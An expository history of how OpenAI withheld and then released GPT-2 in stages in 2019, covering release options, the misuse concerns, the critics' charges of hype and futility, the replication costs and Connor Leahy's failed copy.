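# From staged release to structured access: how AI labs controlled access to language models, 2019–2022

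## Openness in AI research before 2019 and the ways to release a model

Staged release and structured access are two ways for an AI developer to let outsiders use a new model without publishing all of it at once. A developer that stages a release puts the system out in steps and studies the risks between steps. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for the second approach, in which people use a model under the developer's controls and never receive the means to copy or alter it. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT, staged the release of its text-writing model GPT-2 in 2019, withholding the larger versions at first. In 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an online interface. Both choices departed from usual practice in the field, where researchers mostly gave their work away. Much of the argument since then depends on the fact that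 a trained model is a file, and whoever has the file can run it, copy it and change it.

### What a language model is

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, high for "Paris" and close to zero for "banana". To generate text, a program picks one word according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeatedly. Because each pick is random, the same opening can lead to many different continuations, and the person running the model decides how much randomness to allow. The samples in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, came from top-k sampling, in which the program draws only from the k most likely words.

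The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, the model predicts the next word of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. OpenAI trained GPT-2 this way on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The final values of the parameters are called the model's weights. At two bytes each, the largest version's weights fill about three gigabytes, so the product of a long and expensive computation fits on a memory stick.

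Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes what the model does. It takes far less effort than training a new model. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write a review for a given star rating and product category. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) listed translation, dialogue and speech recognition among the systems that people can build from an existing language model, often with less data and computing power than they would otherwise need.

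People can use a model without having its weights. Through an application programming interface (API), a user's software sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only its output.

### What researchers published, and why

In early 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described the norms of machine-learning research as strongly favouring openness. Researchers published a large share of new work in online papers, many of them with source code. Research groups, including those inside large companies, also commonly uploaded trained models to sites such as GitHub, where anyone could download them.

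The openness was never complete. Some papers gave only a rough outline of a system's design, and laboratories sometimes withheld work, usually to protect intellectual property or to avoid losing a race to the next result. Withholding work for the sake of public safety had little precedent. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) charted prominent generative systems by how their makers first released them and found a trend of openness up to GPT-2, with restricted language models more common afterwards. Her chart begins in 2018 and she does not claim it is exhaustive, so it is limited evidence for the earlier years, but it agrees with what Brundage and colleagues saw at the time.

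Researchers had practical reasons for publishing so much. It let others check their results, since outsiders can properly test a paper's reported score only if they can run the model themselves. With the training code and data as well, they can repeat the whole experiment or look for the source of a bias in the training text. Publishing also let later researchers build on existing work, and earlier language models had sped up the field by giving them better starting points for training.

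Open release also helps groups that cannot afford to train a large model but can often afford to fine-tune one. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, is a standard example. Its multilingual version can apply some of what it learns in one language to another, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that open release may therefore help speakers of languages with too few texts to train a model of their own. Solaiman also argues that if only rich companies can build and examine these systems, those companies also decide how the systems behave and which direction the field takes.

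However, a free download is useful only to people who can run the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. This barrier hardly existed in 2018. OpenAI's first GPT, which had less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters, could run on one graphics card.

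### The case for publishing less

A technology is dual use if it can serve both good and harmful ends. Text generators are a clear case, because they predict the next word in the same way whatever the text is for. A model that writes five-star reviews can help a researcher study how reviews work or help a seller post fake ones. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 listed beneficial uses, including writing assistants, better dialogue systems and translation, and harmful ones, including misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords).

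People could already write all of these by hand, so the worry was that AI would make them cheaper to produce. Brundage and colleagues used phishing to explain this. An ordinary phisher sends one crude message to a huge number of people and makes a profit even though almost nobody falls for it. A "spear phisher" studies one victim and writes as a friend or colleague would, which works much better but takes skilled labour. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can send tailored messages to many people, more people can mount such attacks, and it becomes worthwhile to target victims who previously weren't worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues expected fake news to become cheaper to produce in the same way, since publishers had already automated routine financial and sports reports. This was a forecast for roughly the next five years, based on reasoning and expert discussion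 rather than measurements of AI-written phishing.

The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, three of them at OpenAI. Its passage on publication starts from computer security, where researchers who find a serious flaw keep quiet until the maker has had a chance to fix it. Might AI researchers likewise delay some results, or not publish them at all? The authors named several arrangements worth studying:

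- an assessment of risks before publication, at least in areas of special concern;
- "central access", where customers use a capability as a service without seeing its technical details;
- sharing of sensitive results among selected organisations that meet standards of security and ethics;
- rules borrowed from other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology.

OpenAI later tried versions of the middle two options, through its work with partner researchers in 2019 and the GPT-3 API in 2020. In 2018, both were only research questions, and the authors acknowledged that openness had clear benefits. They also recognized that a company might cite safety when its real motive was to stay ahead of competitors, so they asked anyone who departed from openness to state their reasons publicly, where others could judge them.

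They also doubted that limits on the spread of code would fully succeed, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. They hoped that limits would still slow down everyone else. Their example was "deepfakes", pornographic videos with swapped faces, which spread on Reddit in late 2017 until Reddit and other sites cracked down. They thought the crackdown had probably slowed the spread of the technique among less sophisticated users, which is plausible, but they offered no figures.

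In April 2018, OpenAI published a short statement of principles called the Charter. It promised to provide public goods, which for now included "publishing most of our AI research". OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and, in a part people tend to forget, that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important. The Charter offers this only as a forecast and does not state which results would be too risky to publish, how anyone would tell, or who would decide. Ten months later, OpenAI quoted the passage to justify withholding GPT-2. By contrast, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's aims, makes no forecast about publishing research.

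OpenAI's policy team was partly responsible for deciding how to apply that sentence. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, led the team, whose members in 2019 included Miles Brundage, Amanda Askell, Gretchen Krueger and Irene Solaiman. Clark and Brundage had both worked on the Malicious Use report, Brundage while he was still at Oxford, and they also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

### The ways to release a model

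Developers have more options for releasing a model than "open" and "closed", though debates about release often consider only those two. Solaiman arranges the options on a gradient of six levels, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with seven. The table follows both and adds selective disclosure and early access for partner researchers, because OpenAI used them with GPT-2.

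| Way of releasing | What the user can do | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing, except perhaps look at examples that the developer picked | Everything |
| Selective disclosure (such as a paper or a smaller model) | Read the method and try to rebuild the system; run the smaller model | Nothing already published; the rest stays private |
| Early access for partner researchers | Test the withheld model under an agreement | Access through its own servers; for copies it depends on the agreement |
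| Hosted access (a website or app) | Type in requests and read the answers | Any feature, any account, or the whole service |
| API | Build the model into other software; with some APIs, also fine-tune it | The same as with hosted access |
| Gated download | After approval, run, copy and fine-tune the model | Future downloads, but no copy already handed over |
| Open release of the weights | Run, copy and fine-tune the model without asking anyone | Nothing |
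| Full open release (weights, code and data) | All of this, and repeat the training with changes | Nothing |

Staged release has no row in the table because it is a schedule for moving down the rows. The term can mean publishing larger and larger versions of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or releasing a model to larger and larger groups of people, which is how Bengio and colleagues use it. Either way, the developer can cancel later steps but cannot undo a release it has already made. Developers sometimes lose control of the schedule. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

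The largest difference in the table is between the API and the download. A developer that runs the model itself can watch for abuse, close an account, or repair a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this once users have downloaded the model. GitHub or Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a listing, which hinders casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Users can also fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Fine-tuning can quickly remove a refusal, but it has to teach the model anything it never learned. However, the developer has to filter the data before training the model, long before anyone knows how people will use it.

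Even when a model's weights are private, outsiders can collect its answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues warn that this method, called distillation, can spread capabilities from closed models. A published paper reveals more, and Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that other groups reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks. A large language model takes longer to reproduce because others must also gather the data and pay for the computing. A laboratory that publishes its method but keeps the weights private therefore mostly delays replication, and the length of the delay depends on how soon another group is willing to fund the work.

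## February 2019: OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and is accused of hype

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said in the same post that it would not release the trained model. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions, with 117 million parameters. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, which had 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but it did not promise to release anything more.

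### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 was a larger version of GPT, trained on more than ten times as much data. OpenAI collected the data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only pages whose links had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's score of approval from other users. The karma threshold was a simple way to find text that somebody had thought worth reading.

OpenAI then tried the model on standard tests without training it for any of them, which researchers call zero-shot testing. OpenAI reported some results as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

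| Test | GPT-2 | Previous record | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema (working out what a pronoun refers to), accuracy | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage), accuracy | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity | 8.6 | 99 | about 1–2 |
| Children's Book Test (common nouns), accuracy | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), perplexity | 17.5 | 18.3 | unknown |

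People disagreed about how much progress these figures showed. One AI researcher noted on Twitter that GPT-2 was 0.8 points better on WikiText-103 and joked, "So it's dangerous now." Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a long passage. No earlier program had come close to GPT-2's score of 8.6. Zelikman accepted that the method was hardly new and that most of the gain came from more data and computing power. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 was well behind specialised systems in translation, summarisation and question answering.

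The worry was about the text GPT-2 could write. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story that had a named biologist, a plausible university and a description of the valley. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had picked its published samples by hand. Getting a good one usually took a few tries. OpenAI estimated that the model wrote reasonable samples "about 50% of the time" on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. On technical or obscure subjects, the model could do badly. It sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly, or described fires burning under water. OpenAI did not say in the post how many samples it had judged or what it counted as reasonable, so the 50% is best read as an impression.

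OpenAI justified withholding the model by listing misuses it feared, from misleading news to phishing, but it did not estimate how likely they were or how much harm they would do. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to reduce the number of groups that could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue.

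For his Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about how they had reached the decision. A senior member of the organisation, whom he calls Cameron, said colleagues had spent months in 2018 playing with the model and showing its output to outsiders, some of whom urged against releasing it before the American midterm elections in November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron realised how good the model had become while sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting.

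Besides fear of misuse, OpenAI had symbolic and competitive motives. Cameron called the decision "a symbolic thing", a chance to do something other than publish by default. In January 2019 Google researchers had written about a related model, Transformer-XL, and named generating realistic long articles as one of its exciting applications. Cameron expected Google to release such systems in the usual way, and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

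### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

People remember the episode for the phrase "too dangerous to release", which came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's post. OpenAI wrote of "concerns" about malicious applications, and most of those concerns were about large language models in general. Wired's headline called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in the Independent, attributed the judgement to OpenAI, though its second paragraph reported only that the group was worried the software could be misused.

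OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, was also milder when he spoke to reporters. He said in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) that people could use the technology for disinformation if it matured, and he gave that "one or two years". According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI later said it had never meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous, only that it wasn't sure the model was safe.

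The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, but it had some basis in OpenAI's decision. A lab that withholds a model for fear of misuse has decided that the risk of releasing it is too high, at least for now. The headlines left out the uncertainty and presented a worry about a kind of technology as a fact about one product. In 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still misquoted OpenAI as having declared this of GPT-2, with the phrase in quotation marks.

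### Publicity

Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the model to get headlines. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote there that "they intentionally blew it up." He complained that journalists had seen the results early, under an embargo that made every story appear on the same day, while no researcher he knew had seen the large model.

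Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the charge at greater length in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He called the announcement a "puffy press release" for a good but unsurprising result, one he would expect from any of dozens of strong laboratories within a month or two. He thought OpenAI had hyped its work before, when it won coverage in the New York Times for showing that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns unwanted behaviour, which specialists already knew. Even so, Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, and he found it plausible that the fake articles had really worried them.

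The critics were correct on the facts about the press. OpenAI briefed selected journalists under embargo, and MIT Technology Review's reporter was able to test the tool before publication. The Next Web was scathing about the result but described the embargo as normal practice. It complained that OpenAI had put two stories into one email, one about a new system and another about the ethics of publishing such systems in general, and that reporters had predictably merged them.

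Shevlane argues that almost any announcement of this sort would have looked like boasting, because a new capability in AI research brings both credit and risk, so a laboratory that warns about its own model is also claiming a breakthrough. University researchers already resented how easily company laboratories got attention, and they paid more attention to the claim than to the warning. Cameron told him that the staff had expected the reception to be awful. This is an insider's recollection after the event, but it fits with the many doubts OpenAI expressed in the post.

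The evidence supports the accusation of hype only in part. OpenAI deliberately sought attention, partly because it hoped to change how AI researchers published their work, but nothing in the record suggests that it invented its concern about misuse.

The complaint that OpenAI had asserted a danger without measuring it is harder to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected later that month that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks and nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. Even with little time, OpenAI could, for example, have shown people GPT-2's articles next to real ones and asked which they believed. Collaborators at Cornell University ran a study of that kind after the announcement.

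### Futility

Anandkumar thought keeping the weights private would not have helped even if the danger was real. She argued in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that so much was already public, including OpenAI's own paper, that anyone with bad intentions could easily reproduce the work. Lipton agreed, and an assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it within a month or two.

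Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, tried to put a price on it. Jeremy Howard was a co-founder of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, and had helped to develop some of the methods behind these models. OpenAI had not disclosed the cost, so he worked from what it had published about the earlier model:

- GPT had taken eight graphics processors (GPUs) one month to train.
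- GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so training it in a month would take about 80 GPUs.
- Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, and ten of them would cost about $50,000.
- Mistakes and failed attempts might double that, to $100,000.

A patient group could buy eight cheaper cards and finish in ten months for about $20,000. These figures are rough, because Howard assumed that better algorithms and longer training would cancel out. But Shevlane later put the computing cost at a similar $25,000 to $50,000.

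OpenAI had anticipated the objection and conceded most of it in the post, claiming only to gain time. When a reader pointed this out under Lipton's article, Lipton replied that addressing a problem does not mean answering it convincingly, and that withholding this particular model achieved nothing. Howard was less sure of that. He expected the delay to last at least a couple of months, and compared it to how computer security researchers warn people about a flaw before publishing the details. Attackers who learn of a flaw before anyone can prepare for it can do enormous damage in a zero-day attack, and he did not want AI researchers to start treating that as normal.

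Shevlane estimates that a malicious user could not have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2 until four to seven months after OpenAI's announcement. So the forecast of a month or two was too short, and Lipton was wrong that there was nothing to gain.

Only people who could not train the model themselves needed to download it. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government that already ran disinformation campaigns and could easily spend $100,000 on another. Zelikman, who took the other side of the argument, also admitted that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain were the ones best able to build their own models. OpenAI's decision mainly affected the people who worried Howard least. It held back hobbyists, small-time spammers and most academics for some months, but probably made little difference to governments.

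### The cost to science

Anandkumar was also concerned about academics. She said the decision did most harm to students and to researchers in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources of their own. In The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019), a repost of an article from The Verge, she accused OpenAI of using its influence to make machine-learning research "more closed and inaccessible". The EFF contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had published BERT in full less than six months earlier, leading to a great deal of further research. It worried that OpenAI's decision would give a respectable excuse to other companies, which already had commercial reasons to keep their work secret.

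Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that readers believed OpenAI's results because of its reputation, which it had earned through earlier work that anyone could check. He warned that less honest groups would also make large claims and withhold the evidence.

His own article shows the difficulty. Zhang was a careful critic, but he could not run the large model, so he judged its ability, the point in dispute, by the samples OpenAI had posted. At first he linked to the wrong page of samples, and he learned of the mistake only because Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, pointed it out. Zhang then added a correction acknowledging that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought, though he still considered none of them good enough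 for direct misuse.

Withholding the model might also weaken the defence against misuse. Howard believed that the only practical protection against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to detect and answer it, and that a broad community would do this better than one company. Vanya Cohen, who later replicated GPT-2 as a student at Brown University, complained in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that OpenAI had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

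Some of the people Shevlane interviewed doubted that access leads so reliably to defences. One said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Another, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to test models for himself, acknowledged with a laugh that his position had a catch, because by the time open study has shown that people can misuse a model, everyone already has it. A member of OpenAI's policy team said that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI needed experts on disinformation for that.

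These are good reasons not to publish the weights for everyone, but they don't justify withholding them from every outside researcher, and on that point the critics had the stronger argument. The EFF asked for full access for academics. Zelikman, who wanted the model withheld from the public, favoured lending it to non-profit institutions under contract. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had considered a partnership programme for vetted researchers, but it had none in place on the day of the announcement, and reporters could try the large model before most of the people qualified to assess it.

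### The wrong danger

Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review on the first day, "You don't need AI to create fake news," since people could easily write it themselves. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked that every new human could also spread conspiracy theories and asked whether we should stop making babies.

Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that deceptive technologies, unlike destructive ones, lose most of their power once everyone knows how they work. Stalin could fool people by having his enemies removed from photographs because few viewers knew that photographs could be altered. Today schoolchildren can use Photoshop, and the public has learned to doubt what it sees. Zhang concluded that the best protection against text generators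 was to make what they could do as widely known as possible.

This is a better argument for publicity than for releasing the weights. OpenAI could tell people what GPT-2 did without giving them a copy, and the headlines that annoyed so many researchers did much to inform them. Zhang answered that things people build from open models reach a larger public than a research blog ever will, and gave the example of a popular website that displayed computer-generated faces.

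Zhang also thought the writing was too poor to be useful. In the unicorn story, the animals are named after their "distinctive horn" but have four horns in the next sentence. The prompt presents the discovery as new, but a few lines later the story describes it as a two-century-old mystery. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen a fantastical prompt because it would make nonsense less noticeable.

Zelikman replied that propagandists often don't need long or consistent articles. He was more worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When somebody flooded the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, with fake comments in favour of ending net neutrality, people could tell they were fake because nearly all of them followed the same few patterns. Paying people to write thousands of different comments would have been slow and expensive. A model like GPT-2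 could produce endless variations, each too short for the model's lapses to be noticeable.

He did not think people could adapt the way they had adapted to Photoshop, either. Photographs mostly support what someone has said in words, so if we stop trusting the words, we lose much more. Websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might talk only with those they already knew, and he disliked both outcomes.

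Socher's point is strong for fake news stories, because one writer can supply a story that millions read, so making writing easier changes little. It is weaker for fake crowds, where each new voice takes more labour. Brundage and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to tailored phishing in 2018. Even a model that fails half the time could save a propagandist work, since throwing out bad comments is quicker than writing good ones. But in February 2019 nobody had tested whether GPT-2's comments would get past moderators or persuade readers, and six months later OpenAI had still found no attempt to misuse the model.

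### Restraint as practice

One could think OpenAI was sensible to practise restraint with GPT-2 without thinking the model was dangerous. A researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, took this view when Shevlane interviewed him. He thought the harm from software that "makes it easier to generate babbling text" was small compared with the risks of much more powerful future systems. But he wanted developers of those systems to be free to take their time before a release, and he saw OpenAI's decision as an early step towards a norm that would let them.

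Cameron had similarly argued that if researchers did not start to change their publication habits while it "will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready five years later, when it mattered. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed. Zelikman called GPT-2 a good "toy example" and argued that it was better to develop expectations and guidelines on lower-stakes cases. He doubted that the field could regulate itself for long and hoped that the fuss would give lawmakers a reason to act.

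This makes sense, because a developer will make mistakes the first time it tries to release a model cautiously, and those mistakes matter less with GPT-2 than with a system that can do serious damage. Within two weeks of the announcement, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI were debating Anandkumar and other critics on a live panel, which Charrington (2019) broadcast as the podcast *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which OpenAI was a member, thought the release was a useful experiment because it showed how many details a laboratory has to get right. In October, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), which used the case to argue for shared rules.

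Even as practice, a false alarm makes the next warning less credible, and in February 2019 the public heard that scientists had built something terrible, not that a laboratory was rehearsing. The Next Web argued that such coverage damages research and gives politicians a distorted view of what AI can do. Lipton also wanted a serious discussion of malicious use, but thought that a "PR stunt" was the wrong way to start one. Clark later saw a problem with the timing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which he compared the decision to a trade in the financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by acting too early. By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

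OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, but the EFF thought the comparison failed. With GPT-2 there was no software maker to warn and no flaw to repair, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. A laboratory that followed this example would learn to withhold its work on its own judgement for as long as it liked, which is a different habit from the one Buck hoped to encourage.

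In August 2019, after OpenAI had begun to release the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, Chip Huyen, a deep-learning engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that she doubted the staged release had achieved much, because others could copy the model so easily. But she thought it might set a precedent for later projects. Both points seem right. The February decision was flawed as a precedent because OpenAI had not settled when it would stop withholding the model or what evidence would persuade it to stop. Even Zhang, who wanted the model released, would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date.

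## May to November 2019: the staged release and the replications

In early May 2019 OpenAI updated its February post, in which it had refused to release the largest version of GPT-2. It now said it would publish the model by staged release and share the larger versions with partner researchers in the meantime. The pauses between releases were meant to give people time to examine each version, discuss its implications and see the effects of its release. MIT Technology Review later wrote that OpenAI had "revised its stance", which seems accurate, since in February OpenAI had promised only another public discussion. OpenAI still gave no date for releasing the largest version.

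### The four steps

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| Early May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a first analysis of how to detect the output |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a standard legal agreement for lending models |
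| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector and a model card, a short document on the model's uses and known faults |

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It corrected these counts during the year, but the models themselves did not change. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the final step of the release, which came almost nine months after the announcement.

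The set of samples was probably the most useful of the extras. OpenAI published about 250,000 texts for each combination of model size and sampling method, or roughly two million in all. They included output from the two versions it was still withholding, so researchers could train a detector on the largest model's writing without having the model. This partly answered the complaint that withholding the weights held back the defence. But researchers could not learn from a fixed set of samples how the model behaved after fine-tuning or with their own prompts.

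OpenAI released a detector with the final model, but acknowledged that someone with a copy of the detector could run fake text through it and keep only what it failed to flag.

### What OpenAI weighed

For the May release, OpenAI listed some of the considerations behind its decision:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model;
- how much of the work a person still had to do;
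- how likely other groups were to replicate and publish a similar model, and when;
- signs of actual use, plus experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not see;
- demonstrations that a use was possible, such as the generator of Amazon reviews;
- how much people wanted the model for beneficial purposes;
- the opinions of outside experts and others with a stake in the decision.

This was more than OpenAI had offered in February, but OpenAI did not rank the topics or say what finding would stop a release, and it admitted that it was still unsure about some of them. The topics can also conflict. If a model makes coherent text easy to produce, that is a reason to withhold it, but withholding it achieves less if several other groups can build the same thing. In May both considerations favored releasing the 355-million version. OpenAI judged its risk of misuse to be "substantially lower"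 than the full model's, and thought many groups could already train something like it.

In August OpenAI came closer to a rule for release. It planned to publish the full model "in a few months", but said that a finding from one of its partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It did not say how serious either would have to be.

The November decision is the clearest case of evidence affecting the outcome. Partners at Cornell had found that readers thought the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

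### Can a small model tell you about a larger one?

One argument for releasing a model in steps is that the developer can learn from each release. It publishes a small version, watches what people do with it, and uses what it learns to decide about the next size up. If somebody runs a spam campaign with the smallest version, the developer can stop before publishing the larger ones. Even if the developer learns nothing from the small model, the steps give other people time to build detectors, adjust their moderation, or find out that software can write like this.

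OpenAI's staff were also thinking about models that did not exist yet. Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that OpenAI had already begun the research later called scaling laws, which measures how models improve with size. The staff had seen GPT-2's abilities jump between 120 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so they also thought about the larger models that someone could build next. Clark wrote this after such models had arrived, and hindsight may have sharpened his memory, but the GPT-2 paper did report results for all four sizes of the model.

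If abilities jump with size, however, a small model is a poor guide to what a large one can do. Releasing it can still show who wants such a model and what for. In May the developer Adam King put GPT-2 on TalktoTransformer.com, where anyone could try it, and in July a tool called DeepTabNine began using it to complete lines of code. OpenAI had not included programming in the uses it listed in February, so it did learn something from the early releases.

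OpenAI could learn much less from the smaller models about misuse that depends on the quality of the text. A spammer who finds the small model's text too incoherent to use may still want the large one. OpenAI wrote in November that people were more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent, and the larger versions were more reliable and coherent than the smaller ones. Seeing little misuse of the 355-million-parameter version over the summer was therefore weak evidence that the full model would be safe to publish. OpenAI also had only about three or four months between releases to detect misuse, and anyone running a propaganda operation has good reason to hide it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

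The best evidence about the full model came from testing it directly. Cornell could compare the two largest versions only because OpenAI, besides staging the release, had let its partners study the version it was withholding.

Fine-tuning weakens the inference further, because the risk of a release depends partly on how users later change the model, which the developer cannot fully test in advance. Testing the 355-million-parameter version as published shows how well it writes on subjects in general. But if someone fine-tunes it on real product reviews, it might write better fake reviews than a larger model that hasn't been fine-tuned. OpenAI's partners later found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, and that fine-tuning made its output harder to detect. In February, OpenAI had not yet done thorough experiments with fine-tuning.

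Fine-tuning also weakens the case for holding back the larger sizes. If it lets a small model do most of what a spammer wants, then much of the risk comes with the first release, and each later release adds less. On that view, a developer should be most careful about the first release, but OpenAI made its first release on the day it announced the model and was most cautious about the last.

### Connor Leahy's copy

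The schedule depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model first. On 6 June, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained one. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he would publish it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to."

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never worked with this type of network. He estimated that he spent 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600–800 on preparing the data and testing the code. Training would have been the expensive part, but Google lent him the computers for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme for researchers. When he mentioned that he was short of computing power, the staff usually gave him more. He trained the model for about a week on a cluster that he believed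 was more powerful than OpenAI's.

A week after the announcement, Leahy (2019) changed his mind and explained why in a post titled *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. In a short *Addendum*, he reported that his model was much weaker than he had thought. He had announced it in a hurry, with faulty measurements, and OpenAI had since helped him measure it properly. The table compares his results with the best results before GPT-2, as OpenAI reported them in February.

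| Test (perplexity, lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Record before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| Penn Tree Bank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The copy did worse on all three tests than the systems GPT-2 had beaten. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could, so his model's weakness must have come from the details. OpenAI had not published its training code, and Leahy had to guess how it changed the learning rate during training and how it joined web pages into one stream of text. He also used a different algorithm for adjusting the parameters, because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had. The critics who estimated the cost of a replication in February mostly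 counted processors. Leahy's result suggests that know-how was also an obstacle, at least for a student working alone, and that OpenAI gained something by withholding the code as well as the weights. It may not have gained much, since Leahy thought he had found the faults and could fix them easily.

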